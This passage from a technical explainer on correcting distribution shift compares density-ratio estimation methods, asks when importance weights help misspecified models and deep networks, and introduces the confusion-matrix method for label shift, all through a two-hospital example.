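Kanamori and colleagues use the same kind of function but minimise its squared error, ½ E_p[(ŵ − w)²]. The true ratio w is unknown, but it drops out when the square is expanded. Since w·p = q, the expression equals

½ E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ] + constant.

Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives the objective of least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF:

(1/(2n)) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)² − (1/m) Σⱼ ŵ(tⱼ) + λ Σₗ αₗ, with every αₗ ≥ 0.

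The last term keeps the coefficients small. A variant called unconstrained LSIF (uLSIF) drops the condition αₗ ≥ 0, which reduces the problem to a system of linear equations. The estimated ratio can then be negative in places, and the user replaces negative weights with zero. Both versions return a function. Kanamori and colleagues also give a formula for uLSIF's leave-one-out cross-validation score, so tuning takes little computation.

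Their analysis of LSIF's accuracy assumes that the number of target inputs grows faster than the square of the number of source inputs. For 100,000 source records, that square is ten billion. The method can still run with fewer target inputs, but B cannot use this analysis to judge how well it would work.

### A classifier that tells source from target

The fourth approach pools the two samples, marks each record "source" or "target" and trains an ordinary probabilistic classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule,

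w(x) = (n/m) · P(target | x) / P(source | x).

The classifier minimises its usual loss, such as the logistic loss, and can be tuned with ordinary cross-validation. The method needs no constraint to prevent negative weights, because odds are never negative. It also returns a function that gives a weight for any input.

The factor n/m corrects for the different sample sizes. With 100,000 source records and 60 target records, the factor is 1,667, so the classifier should give a patient who is equally common at both hospitals a target probability of 0.0006. If it returns 0.0012 instead, the weight doubles.

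Some classifiers give biased density ratios when the samples differ in size. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) tests a boosted classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, on samples ranging from 500 against 500 to 100 against 900. The unequal sizes biased the estimated ratios upward. The experiment used few trees and small steps to isolate the effect of the classifier's starting value, so a longer fit should have less bias, but B's imbalance is far greater than nine to one. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) adds that poor overlap between the samples can also cause severe bias, and recommends estimating relative ratios by another method.

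### What the four methods have in common

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori treat all four methods as special cases of one framework. A simple case shows how close they are. Sort the patients into cells, such as "over 70 with high blood pressure", and let the estimated weight be constant within each cell. Without any smoothing, KLIEP and LSIF then give the same answer:

ŵ = (share of B's patients in the cell) / (share of A's patients in the cell).

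A classifier with a separate probability for each cell also gives this answer. So does kernel mean matching, if two patients count as similar only when they share a cell and the weight within a cell is split evenly. All four methods rely on counting patients, and they differ mainly in how they share information between neighbouring patients. If B has too few patients for reliable counts, changing the objective will not help much.

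### Empty cells

Suppose there are 100 cells, all equally likely at B, and B has 50 target inputs. The probability that a given cell receives none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, so about 60 cells are empty. The counting estimator gives every source record in those cells a weight of zero, even though patients of all 100 kinds come to B.

Now suppose A's patients are also spread evenly over the cells, so that the correct weight is 1 everywhere. A has about 1,000 labelled records per cell, and the correction discards 60% of A's records even though there is no shift to correct. The effective sample size is still about 34,000 out of 100,000, so it gives little warning of the problem.

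A small target sample makes the weighted risk estimate less precise. If a classifier makes no mistakes in half of the cells and errs on 40% of patients in the other half, its error rate is 20%. The weighted estimate averages the error rates of the cells that B's 50 patients fall in, so its standard error is 0.2/√50, or 2.8 percentage points. If those 50 patients were labelled, an estimate from their labels alone would have a standard error of 5.7 points. A's labels remove the randomness of individual diagnoses but not the randomness in which 50 patients B happened to see, so another million records from A would leave the standard error at 2.8 points.

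*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* splits the error of the weighted average accordingly:

R_q(f) − R̂_ŵ(f) = E_p[(w − ŵ) ℓ] + (E_p[ŵ ℓ] − R̂_ŵ(f)).

More labeled source data reduces the second part, which is ordinary sampling noise, but not the first, which is the bias from wrong weights.

General convergence results also suggest that having few target inputs limits the accuracy of the estimated ratio. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) note in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that the smaller of the two samples determines how fast KLIEP's error falls. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) quote a rate for kernel-based estimators in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* of min(n, m)^(−1/(2(1+γ))), where γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the ratio's form. With 60 target inputs,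 that factor is between 0.13 and 0.36 however many records A supplies.

B's 50,000 unreviewed records could easily fill 100 cells. But ten yes/no inputs define 1,024 cells, and twenty define about a million. If a million cells were equally likely, 50,000 records would leave 95% of them empty. Having many target records is therefore enough only when the ratio is simple or each record has few inputs.

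### Smoothing

B can avoid zero weights by adding an imaginary patient to every cell before counting. In the example above, this raises an empty cell's share from 0 to 1/150 and its weight from 0 to 0.67. Where the true weight is 1, the typical error in a cell's weight falls from 1.4 to 0.5.

The same smoothing makes the estimate worse where the shift is real. Suppose one cell holds 10% of B's patients and 1% of A's, so its true weight is 10. On average, five of the 50 patients sampled from B would fall in that cell. Adding the imaginary patients gives an expected weight of (6/150)/0.01, or 4. Smoothing raises the typical error from 4.2 to 6.2. Adding more imaginary patients would move every weight closer to 1, and the result would approach source-only training.

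In kernel estimators, the width σ controls the amount of smoothing. A wide kernel lets each of B's patients raise the weight of many source patients, including some who are quite different. A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to source patients who are not close to anyone on B's list. The penalty λ in LSIF also adds bias because it shrinks the coefficients. Cross-validation can help find a compromise, but it has to use the same few target inputs.

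### Classifiers that separate the samples perfectly

A flexible enough classifier can memorise 60 target patients. It then gives every source record a target probability near zero, so every weight is near zero. Rescaling the weights to average 1 does not help, because their remaining differences depend on how the classifier behaves between the memorised points, not on how common each kind of patient is at B. Testing on held-out patients reveals the problem, since the classifier will fail to recognise new patients from B.

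Perfect separation can also reflect a real difference between the populations. If they barely overlap, even a well-tested classifier will almost always be right, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the weights are good. A classifier can assign a source record a target probability of 0.0001 or 0.000001 and be correct either way, but the weights differ by a factor of 100. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared when the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded about 20.

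*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses two Gaussians to explain why more data improves the estimate slowly. To learn the ratio, the classifier needs some examples from each Gaussian that fall on the other's side of the midpoint between the means. The number of samples this takes grows exponentially with the squared distance between the means. If the means are six standard deviations apart, there is a 92% chance that none of 60 target inputs falls on the source's side.

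### Telescoping estimation

Rhodes and colleagues replace the one easy classification problem with several harder ones. They place intermediate populations r₁, …, r_K between the target and the source and write the ratio as a product:

q/p = (q/r₁) · (r₁/r₂) · … · (r_K/p).

The method has three steps.

1. Pair a random target patient t with a random source patient x and mix them. The k-th intermediate patient is √(1 − aₖ²)·t + aₖ·x, where aₖ rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. For inputs that cannot be averaged, such as yes/no answers, take some inputs from t and the rest from x.
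2. Train a classifier to separate each population from the next one in the chain. In practice the classifiers share most of one neural network.
3. Convert each classifier's odds to a ratio and multiply the ratios.

One demonstration used 10,000 samples from each of two Gaussians, one a million times narrower than the other. The estimate from a single classifier with only one coefficient to fit was far from correct, and multiplying the sample size improved it only slowly. The telescoping estimate was almost exact.

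One weakness is that each classifier trains on its own intermediate patients but must score real source patients, who may look quite different. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this a problem in their experiments but say it needs more analysis. Later work builds the chain differently. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses a single multi-class classifier, and *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) creates the intermediate samples with diffusion bridges, which are random paths from one distribution to the other.

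Telescoping would help Hospital B less than these results suggest. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a weighted average needs roughly exp(KL) source examples even when the weights are exact. At a divergence of 20, that is nearly 500 million, so A's 100,000 records would be too few even if the ratio were estimated well. The intermediate patients are also mixtures that reuse the same 60 patients from B, so they add no information about kinds of patients missing from those 60.

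### Using fewer inputs

A density ratio is much easier to estimate over two or three inputs than over thirty, and using fewer inputs also makes the true weights less extreme. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that removing inputs never lowers the effective sample size that the true weights give in a large sample. In the earlier Gaussian example, where five inputs each shift by one standard deviation, keeping only two raises the effective sample size of 10,000 source examples from 67 to 1,353.

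In one simulation, decision trees were given a million source examples and the exact weights. The outcome depended on only one input, but every input shifted. The trees' target error rose with the number of irrelevant inputs, even though the density ratio did not have to be estimated.

They then tested feature selection on ten public datasets. They added columns of random noise until each dataset had at least 32 features, and created shifts so strong that the effective sample size was under 1% of the sample. They simulated many shifts and kept the 75 per dataset where a decision tree trained on source data did worst compared with one trained on target data. The selection step used source labels to pick at most 15 features that carried the most information about the outcome. A logistic regression then estimated the weights from well over a thousand target inputs. The table averages the results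 over the ten datasets, with the error of unweighted training on all features set to 1.

| Inputs and weights | Classification error | Datasets improved | Regression error | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, true weights | 1.28 | 0 of 10 | 1.34 | 1 of 10 |
| All inputs, estimated weights | 1.17 | 0 of 10 | 1.17 | 2 of 10 |
| Selected inputs, estimated weights | 0.95 | 6 of 10 | 0.92 | 9 of 10 |

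With all the inputs, the true weights made classification worse on every dataset. They also did worse than the weights estimated by penalised logistic regression, probably because the estimated weights were less extreme. When inputs were selected before weighting, classification improved on average. But Maia Polo and Vicente did not test the selected inputs without weights, so some or all of the gain may come from removing noise columns. They argue that decision trees are robust to such columns, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

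#### Dropping an input that matters

Removing an input can break the covariate-shift assumption. Suppose that at both hospitals the disease affects 5% of patients aged 70 or under and 20% of older patients. As in the earlier example, 10% of A's patients and 40% of B's are over 70. If the classifier ignores age, otherwise identical patients have a 6.5% risk at A and 11% at B. The covariate shift has become a conditional shift, which weights based on the remaining inputs cannot correct.

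Selection based on A's labels makes this mistake more likely, because an input that hardly matters at A can matter a great deal at B. Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, try to avoid it by searching for combinations of inputs that predict well after reweighting and leave a large effective sample size. They simulated twelve inputs, one of which was an excellent predictor in the target but useless to a linear model in the source. With 200 examples from each population, reducing the data to a single dimension cut the average error from 0.25 to 0.14. When they changed only how the two relevant inputs were related in the source, the method could no longer identify which one mattered in the target, and its error rose to 0.22.

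On real datasets, the reduction helped only in some cases. Wang and Rudin also compared their method with target-only training, which is rarely done. They predicted depression from 27 inputs in a US health survey, with the whole survey as the source and people aged 18 to 24, about a tenth of the sample, as the target. A model trained on the young people alone did far worse than every model that used the full survey, including the unweighted one. The one-dimensional method's advantage was largest when labels were scarce and had mostly disappeared at 1,500 labels, about 150 of them from the subgroup. Plain weighting did better than no weighting only once there were around 1,000 labels.

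This is encouraging for B, but the task was favourable. The subgroup was part of the source, so the source was certain to cover it. The target-only model was also a weak baseline, because it had 27 candidate inputs and at most about 150 people to learn from.

### Matching a few averages

B may not need the whole ratio. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, choose a short list of functions Φ(x), such as age and squared age, and compute their averages over the target inputs. Among all weights that reproduce these averages on the source, the method picks the most even ones. They have the form

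wᵢ ∝ exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)),

with one coefficient in ξ for each average. An average over 60 patients has a standard error of 0.13 standard deviations, so B can estimate a few averages tolerably well.

The chosen averages must capture everything that affects the loss. Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which the target puts half its patients at −2 and half at +2, while the reweighted source has them at −1 and +1. Both means are zero, but half the target patients fall above a classifier threshold of 1.5 and none of the reweighted source patients do. For linear models with squared loss, matching the averages of all inputs, their squares and their pairwise products is enough. With ten inputs that makes 65 averages, which is more than the number of patients in B. The method also has no exact solution if no weighting of A's records can reproduce B's averages.

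### Theory for ratios without a maximum

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* treats regression problems without the usual assumption that the density ratio w is bounded. The method first estimates the relative ratio φ = w / (αw + 1 − α), then caps the estimate and converts it back to a density ratio with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ). The cap rises as the number of target inputs grows.

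The theory replaces the maximum with two other assumptions. Some moment E_p[wᵏ] with k above 2 must be finite, and φ must be smooth, to a degree measured by a number ι of at least 1/2. With m unlabelled inputs from each population, the error of the estimated ratio is then at most a constant times

m^(−(1 − 4/k) · ι/(2ι + 1)).

This bound shrinks only if k is above 4. For bell-shaped populations with equal means, the target's variance must therefore be less than 4/3 of the source's. If all moments are finite and φ is only as smooth as the theory requires, the exponent approaches 1/4. Increasing the target inputs from 60 to 50,000 would then reduce the bound by a factor of about five.

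The guarantee also requires a minimum sample size. With a Gaussian kernel and 95% confidence, it needs at least 6,700 target inputs for the smoothest ratios and about 1.2 million for the roughest. These sizes are sufficient for the proof, and the method may need far fewer inputs in practice, but the guarantee does not cover a sample of 60.

For the regression step, the main corollary also assumes at least as many target inputs (m) as source labels (n). Reaching nearly the best possible rate for every degree of outcome smoothness the corollary considers requires m to be at least n^(1 + 1/(2ι)). For the roughest ratios that means n², so 50,000 target inputs would be enough for about 224 source labels. A's other labels could still be useful, but the corollary does not cover them.

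### Debiased estimators

Another approach accepts that the weights will be wrong and tries to limit the consequences. Kato and colleagues do this with a second model, f̂, that predicts the outcome from the inputs. They fit f̂ to A's labelled records and use its predictions as substitute labels for B's patients. For a final model g and squared loss, the estimated target risk is

(1/m) Σⱼ (f̂(tⱼ) − g(tⱼ))² + (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) [ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² − (f̂(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ].

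The first sum measures how far g is from the substitute labels. The second uses A's real labels to correct for mistakes in f̂. Errors in the weights do not affect which g comes out best in a large sample if f̂ is right, and errors in f̂ cancel if the weights are right. When both are somewhat wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so errors of 0.3 and 0.1 contribute about 0.03.

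However, the method requires a good outcome model and a bounded ratio, and the product of their estimation errors must shrink faster than 1/√min(n, m). It also requires sample splitting, in which one half of each sample trains f̂ and ŵ, the other half evaluates the risk, and then the halves swap. With 60 target inputs, each half has 30. The theory assumes that the number of target inputs grows in proportion to the source, and the first sum still depends on which patients B happened to see, so debiasing cannot fill the empty cells.

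Kato and colleagues also propose a version that uses g's own model family in place of f̂. It needs no separate outcome model, but it works only if the estimated ratio approaches the true one.

Their simulations had two inputs, 1,000 source examples and 500 target inputs. When the true relation was curved and g was a straight-line model, the mean squared error was 7.3 without weights, 3.8 with uLSIF weights and 3.1 with the debiased method. When g had the correct form, the errors were 1.01, 1.02 and 1.08, so debiasing was slightly worse than using no weights. For a yes/no outcome and a straight-line model, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.194, 0.195 and 0.189.

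A flexible kernel regression, trained on the source without weights, scored 1.03 on the curved problem and 0.158 on the yes/no problem, beating the debiased straight-line model by a wide margin on both. Kato and colleagues attribute most of their method's improvement to the flexible model inside it, and they intend the method for cases where the final model has to be simple. If Hospital B doesn't need a simple model, it could use the flexible one directly, without estimating any weights.

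## When weights do not change the classifier

Kato and colleagues' flexible regression did well without weights because, under covariate shift, a model that can represent the true probability of disease exactly will learn it from either hospital's patients, if it has enough of them. In a large sample, weights therefore change the result only when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true probability.

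### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is y = x² plus noise. Inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 in both populations, with mean 0 in the source and mean 1 in the target. The best straight line is y = 1 for the source and y = 2x for the target. As the source sample grows, unweighted training approaches y = 1, and training with exact weights approaches y = 2x. Flattening the weights with an exponent of 0.5 gives the intermediate line y = x + 0.75. On the target, the mean squared error beyond the noise is 7 for y = 1 and 2 for y = 2x.

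A quadratic model behaves differently. It recovers y = x² with or without weights, so weights can't improve it.

The same reasoning applies to classification with the logistic loss. For a patient with given measurements, predicting the true probability of disease minimizes the expected loss, and multiplying that loss by a positive weight does not change this. If the model can give the true probability for every patient, doing so is optimal under any positive weights. Otherwise, it must be wrong about some patients, and the weights influence which ones.

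This argument requires weights that depend only on the inputs. Weights that depend on the label change the best prediction for each patient, so they can matter even for a correct model. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (Gogolashvili, 2023) illustrates the difference with a cubic relation. Under covariate shift, only the quadratic model, which is too simple to represent the cubic, needed weights. When the distribution of outcomes shifted instead, omitting the weights raised the error of both the quadratic and the cubic model.

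### When the model is correct

Shimodaira showed that for a correct model, no weighted fit beats the unweighted one as the sample size goes to infinity. That left open how well the unweighted fit does in finite samples, and whether a different kind of method could beat it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) address both questions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable, which for logistic regression is ordinary training with the logistic loss.

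They prove that, once the source sample is large enough, the target risk of the unweighted fit exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most a constant times

Tr(I_q I_p⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here d is the number of coefficients and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fisher information matrices I_p and I_q measure how precisely source and target examples determine the coefficients. The bound is large when the source says little about a coefficient that matters a lot for the target.

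The result requires covariate shift, a correct model, a smooth loss with a single minimum, and source inputs that vary enough to determine every coefficient. The density ratio can be unbounded, and the method uses no target data, so neither kind of scarcity affects it.

Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches this one up to a constant and the logarithm. It covers every method that learns from source labels alone, including methods that know the target's input distribution exactly. So if the model is correct, even 50,000 unlabelled records from Hospital B could not improve the rate. It does not cover methods that use target labels.

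In linear regression with d inputs, source variance 1, target variance t² and a mean shift of m, the trace is |m|² + t²d. With ten inputs of variance 1 in both populations and no shift, the trace is 10. If every mean moves by half a standard deviation, the trace rises to 12.5, so 10,000 unweighted source examples are worth about 8,000 target examples. For a fit with exact weights, the corresponding large-sample figure is 148, so the same examples are worth only about 680. If every mean moves by a full standard deviation, the unweighted examples are worth 5,000, whereas the formula for weighted averages gave an effective size of less than one.

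The guarantee holds only above a minimum sample size n. In a logistic-regression example, Ge and colleagues need n to exceed a multiple of d⁴(1 + r⁶), where d is the number of inputs and r is the distance they move. With d = 10 and r = 2, d⁴(1 + r⁶) is already 650,000, more than Hospital A's sample size. They say this threshold may be higher than necessary.

### How wrong the model has to be

Ge and colleagues show that for misspecified models, weighted maximum likelihood can converge to the right answer when unweighted maximum likelihood does not. Their bound on the weighted fit's error in finite samples requires the density ratio to have a maximum. They prove that weighting is optimal only for a specially constructed example, not for misspecified models in general.

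The line example gives a rough estimate of how many training examples, n, are needed before weighting reduces the target error. Suppose the curve is gentler, y = x + εx², with noise of variance 1. Using the source's best line instead of the target's adds 5ε² to the target error. Sampling noise adds about 3/n to the error of the unweighted fit and 8/n to that of the weighted fit. Weighting therefore gives a lower error once n exceeds roughly 1/ε², which is 100 examples when ε is 0.1 and 10,000 when ε is 0.01.

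With 100,000 source records, exact weights help even when the curve is slight, but at ε = 0.01 they reduce the error by at most 0.0005, compared with a noise variance of 1. Hospital B would have to estimate the weights with only 60 target inputs, and the estimation errors could easily exceed that gain. Weights are more likely to help when the model is badly wrong for B's patients.

Ge and colleagues argue that their results for correctly specified models increasingly apply in practice, because large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct. But flexibility alone does not satisfy their conditions. The theorem also requires enough source data to determine every coefficient, and a network with more parameters than training examples does not have enough.

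### Flexible curves and capped weights

Kernel regression makes it possible to study flexible models without this restriction. Kernel ridge regression fits a curve f by minimising

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ measures the curve's roughness and λ sets the penalty on it. The choice of kernel determines which curves are available. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the true curve is one of them.

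If no weight exceeds M, the unweighted fit provably achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for many common kernels. This requires the right penalty λ, which depends on M but not on the rest of the density ratio. For one typical class of kernels, the squared error is at most of order (M log n / n)^(2/3), and the best λ is proportional to M^(−1/3). Raising M from 1 to 8 therefore halves the best λ and quadruples the error bound.

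An unweighted fit therefore still has to account for the shift, through the strength and form of its penalty. Cross-validation on A's records would select a penalty to suit A's patients, which may be too strong for B's. Ma and colleagues also analyse a fit that instead caps roughness at the true curve's level, which works well without a shift. For some pairs of populations with M around n^(2/3), the capped fit's worst-case error does not shrink as n grows. The penalised fit's error still shrinks, at a rate of about n^(−2/9), because it can use a curve rougher than the true one.

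Ma and colleagues prove that weighted ridge regression with weights capped at √(n E_p[w²]) is nearly optimal when the density ratio is unbounded but E_p[w²] is finite. The result also assumes that the kernel's basis functions are bounded. They explain why their proof for the unweighted fit does not carry over to this case, but they don't prove that the unweighted fit fails.

For 100,000 records and ten inputs that each move by half a standard deviation, their cap is about 1,100, which is so high that only one record in ten million would have a larger weight. This is much gentler than the clipping Cortes and colleagues tried.

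In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) do not assume that the true curve is available to the model. They prove that the fit then approaches the available curve closest to the true one, measured on the population the weights represent. Without weights, that population is the source, and with kernels such as the linear and polynomial ones, the resulting bias remains at any sample size. A Gaussian kernel can approximate any reasonable curve, so the bias disappears as the sample grows, whatever the weights.

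They also find that capping can speed up learning when the density ratio is unbounded. For one level of smoothness, when large weights are rare but unbounded, their bound on the root mean squared error shrinks like n^(−0.25) with the full weights. A suitable cap that rises with n brings the rate close to the n^(−0.4) achieved with bounded weights. At 100,000 records, ignoring constants, these two rates give 0.056 and 0.010. If the true curve is available, these guarantees also bound how often a classifier based on the fitted curve makes avoidable mistakes.

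In one simulation by Gogolashvili and colleagues, source inputs had mean 0 and variance 0.5, and target inputs had mean 1.5 and variance 0.3. With a Gaussian kernel and a smooth true curve, the unweighted fit was slightly better than the weighted one when each used its best penalty. When the true curve was almost a step, exact weights helped. A Gaussian kernel can approximate a step, but not well from a limited sample, so weights can still help a flexible model that would not need them with unlimited data. In a second simulation, which used the smooth curve and polynomial kernels, weights clearly helped the straight-line model.

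### Why weights fade in deep networks

Training a deep network can cancel the effect of the weights even when the classifier needs them. This happens when the network can separate the training data, meaning that it can classify every training example correctly.

Put one sick patient at x = 1 and one healthy patient at x = −1, and give the sick patient a weight of 256. Let the classifier's score be a(x − b), where b is the boundary and a is the steepness. With an exponential loss, which the logistic loss resembles for confident correct predictions, the weighted loss is

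256 e^(−a(1 − b)) + e^(−a(1 + b)).

For a given steepness a, the best boundary is b = −log(256)/(2a), or about −2.8/a. At a steepness of 5, the boundary is at −0.55, much closer to the healthy patient. At 50, it is at −0.055, almost halfway between the two patients. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the coefficients in small steps that lower the loss. A steeper score lowers the loss for both patients, so gradient descent keeps making the score steeper, and the effect of the weight fades.

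With more patients and inputs, the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights cannot change this boundary. Giving a patient a weight of 256 is equivalent to including that patient 256 times. The copies all sit in the same place, so the boundary with the largest margin does not move.

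*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers with any weights between two fixed positive limits. It also proves that, for certain neural networks, the largest achievable margin does not depend on the weights when the penalty on large coefficients is vanishingly small. The weights must be positive, because a weight of zero removes a record and can move the boundary. Some of the estimation methods described earlier produce zero weights.

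An unweighted fit of a correct model classifies Hospital B's patients well, but a maximum-margin boundary may not. That boundary depends on the patients nearest to it, who may be unusual at B. Wang and colleagues study a class-imbalance problem in which the maximum-margin classifier's error on a balanced target is at least 1/8, while the error of a suitably weighted alternative approaches zero.

Weights still change a simple model on many medical datasets. Logistic regression with twenty inputs is unlikely to separate 100,000 patients by diagnosis, because patients with similar results often have different diagnoses. Xu and colleagues prove that when a linear classifier cannot separate the data, weights still affect it in the limit.

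### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first raised this concern for practical networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number.

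On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure comes from majority votes over nine networks, which removes some randomness, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, the choice of weights seems to have mattered little by the end of training.

The effect of the weights still faded when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, since the network could memorise the wrong labels too. An L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients, partly restored the effect. The two-patient example shows why this is plausible, since a penalty that keeps the steepness at 5 also keeps the boundary at −0.55. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the steepness in this way, and it did not restore the effect.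 Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why.

Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect on the predictions that weighting the loss did not undo. Discarding source records is therefore an alternative to weighting when the source is large.

These experiments used class weights, so they tested label shift. The argument about separable data also applies to covariate-shift weights, but the experiments do not show how quickly their effect would fade.

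### Keeping the effect of the weights

Xu and colleagues answer that weights can matter long before training converges. For linear classifiers on separable data, the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps. Weights that emphasise examples near the boundary speed up this convergence, but density ratios may emphasise other examples.

They also bound a network's error on the target after training on a finite sample. For any chosen margin γ, the bound adds two main terms:

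- the density-weighted share of source examples that the network classifies wrongly or with a margin below γ
- a term proportional to √E_p[w²] / (γ√n).

Training with the density ratio as the weight can reduce the first term by giving important examples wider margins, but it cannot remove E_p[w²] from the second term. The bound shows how weighting might help but does not guarantee that a weighted network will beat an unweighted one.

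Xu and colleagues also tried learning the weights and the classifier together by minimising a single weighted loss, but the weights drifted towards a constant, which removed the correction. Dynamic importance weighting instead repeatedly estimates the weights from target examples.

With early stopping or an L2 penalty, the weights still affect the classifier, but the size of the effect depends on settings unrelated to the density ratio. Two hospitals could use the same weights and get different corrections because one trained for longer. Byrd and Lipton leave open how to choose the stopping time or the penalty. Hospital B could test the options on its 60 labelled patients, but that is too few to detect small differences in accuracy.

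Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. The exponential loss shrinks so quickly that any fixed weight eventually stops mattering as the score gets steeper. They use a loss that falls more slowly for confident correct predictions, such as 1/z^α for a score z. In the two-patient example with α = 1, the loss is 256/(a(1 − b)) + 1/(a(1 + b)). The best boundary is b = −0.88 at every steepness a, so longer training does not cancel the weight's effect.

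For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent with this loss provably approaches a boundary that depends on the weights. In neural-network experiments on an image dataset with classes of unequal size and on a face dataset, the new loss raised test accuracy by as much as 9% over the usual loss with weights.

However, the density ratio may no longer be the right weight for this loss. In the paper's theoretical example, one class is τ times as common as the other in the source, and the two are equally common in the target. The usual correction would give the rarer class a relative weight of τ, but the paper's guarantee with α = 1 requires about τ³. For a tenfold imbalance, the weight would be about 1,000 instead of 10. The example concerns label shift with far more input features than training examples, so it does not provide a rule for choosing Hospital B's weights.

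### More recent tests and pretrained models

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with weights up to 128 to 1. The differences in predictions disappeared after about 230 passes through the data. An L2 penalty again restored part of the effect when the classes were balanced, but did not help when they were unbalanced.

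Vo also tested covariate shift by grouping cats and dogs as animals, and cars and trucks as vehicles, then changing the mix within each group. All methods, including a model trained without any shift, had an accuracy of around 0.503 on the test images. This is close to random guessing, so the experiment cannot show whether weighting helps.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) applied density-ratio weights during *pretraining*, when a model is trained on a large general dataset before being adapted to a particular task. The models in the study learn a new task from examples in their input. The weights made the distribution of pretraining tasks roughly uniform over the range they covered. Weighting gave a small improvement under large shifts when the tasks came from a heavy-tailed distribution. The effect was practically negligible with another family of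 distributions. The experiment used mathematical prediction tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about adapting a pretrained classifier to new patients.

Byrd and Lipton (2019) ran a test closer to that situation, fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as matching took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so the weights would still affect its predictions when training stops. They did not test whether this effect makes the model more accurate on a shifted target.

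## Correcting for changed class frequencies

Under label shift, a record's weight depends only on its diagnosis. The weight is w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the frequency of class y at Hospital B divided by its frequency at Hospital A. With k classes there are k weights but only k − 1 unknowns, because B's class frequencies must add up to 1. For a yes/no diagnosis, the only unknown is the prevalence at B, the share of its patients who have the disease. The number of unknowns doesn't grow with the number of inputs, whereas under covariate shift twenty yes/no inputs defined about a million cells, each with its own weight.

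If B's 60 records have confirmed diagnoses, B can estimate the prevalence by counting the sick patients. At a prevalence of 20%, this estimate has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. B can also estimate it from records with no diagnoses. Chow (2022) admits in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* that this looks puzzling at first, because it means estimating the distribution of a variable that nobody has observed.

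### The confusion-matrix method

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, solve the problem with a classifier trained at A. Its prediction ŷ depends only on a patient's measurements. Under label shift, sick patients have the same distribution of measurements at both hospitals, so the classifier flags the same share of them at both. The same holds for healthy patients. Hence q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y), and the share of B's patients who receive prediction i is

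q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i, y = j) w(j).

The numbers p(ŷ = i, y = j) form the confusion matrix C, which records how often each prediction goes with each true class at A. Writing μ for the shares of the predictions at B, the equation becomes μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ. The method has four steps:

1. Split A's records in half and train a classifier on the first half.
2. Estimate C on the second half.
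3. Run the classifier on B's unlabelled records to get μ.
4. Solve for w, replace any negative weights with zero and retrain on the first half with weighted losses.

The method requires label shift, a source that contains every class found at B, and a confusion matrix that has an inverse. The classifier itself can be biased or inaccurate. With two classes, the equation reduces to a formula that González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call "adjusted classify and count":

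prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

### A worked example

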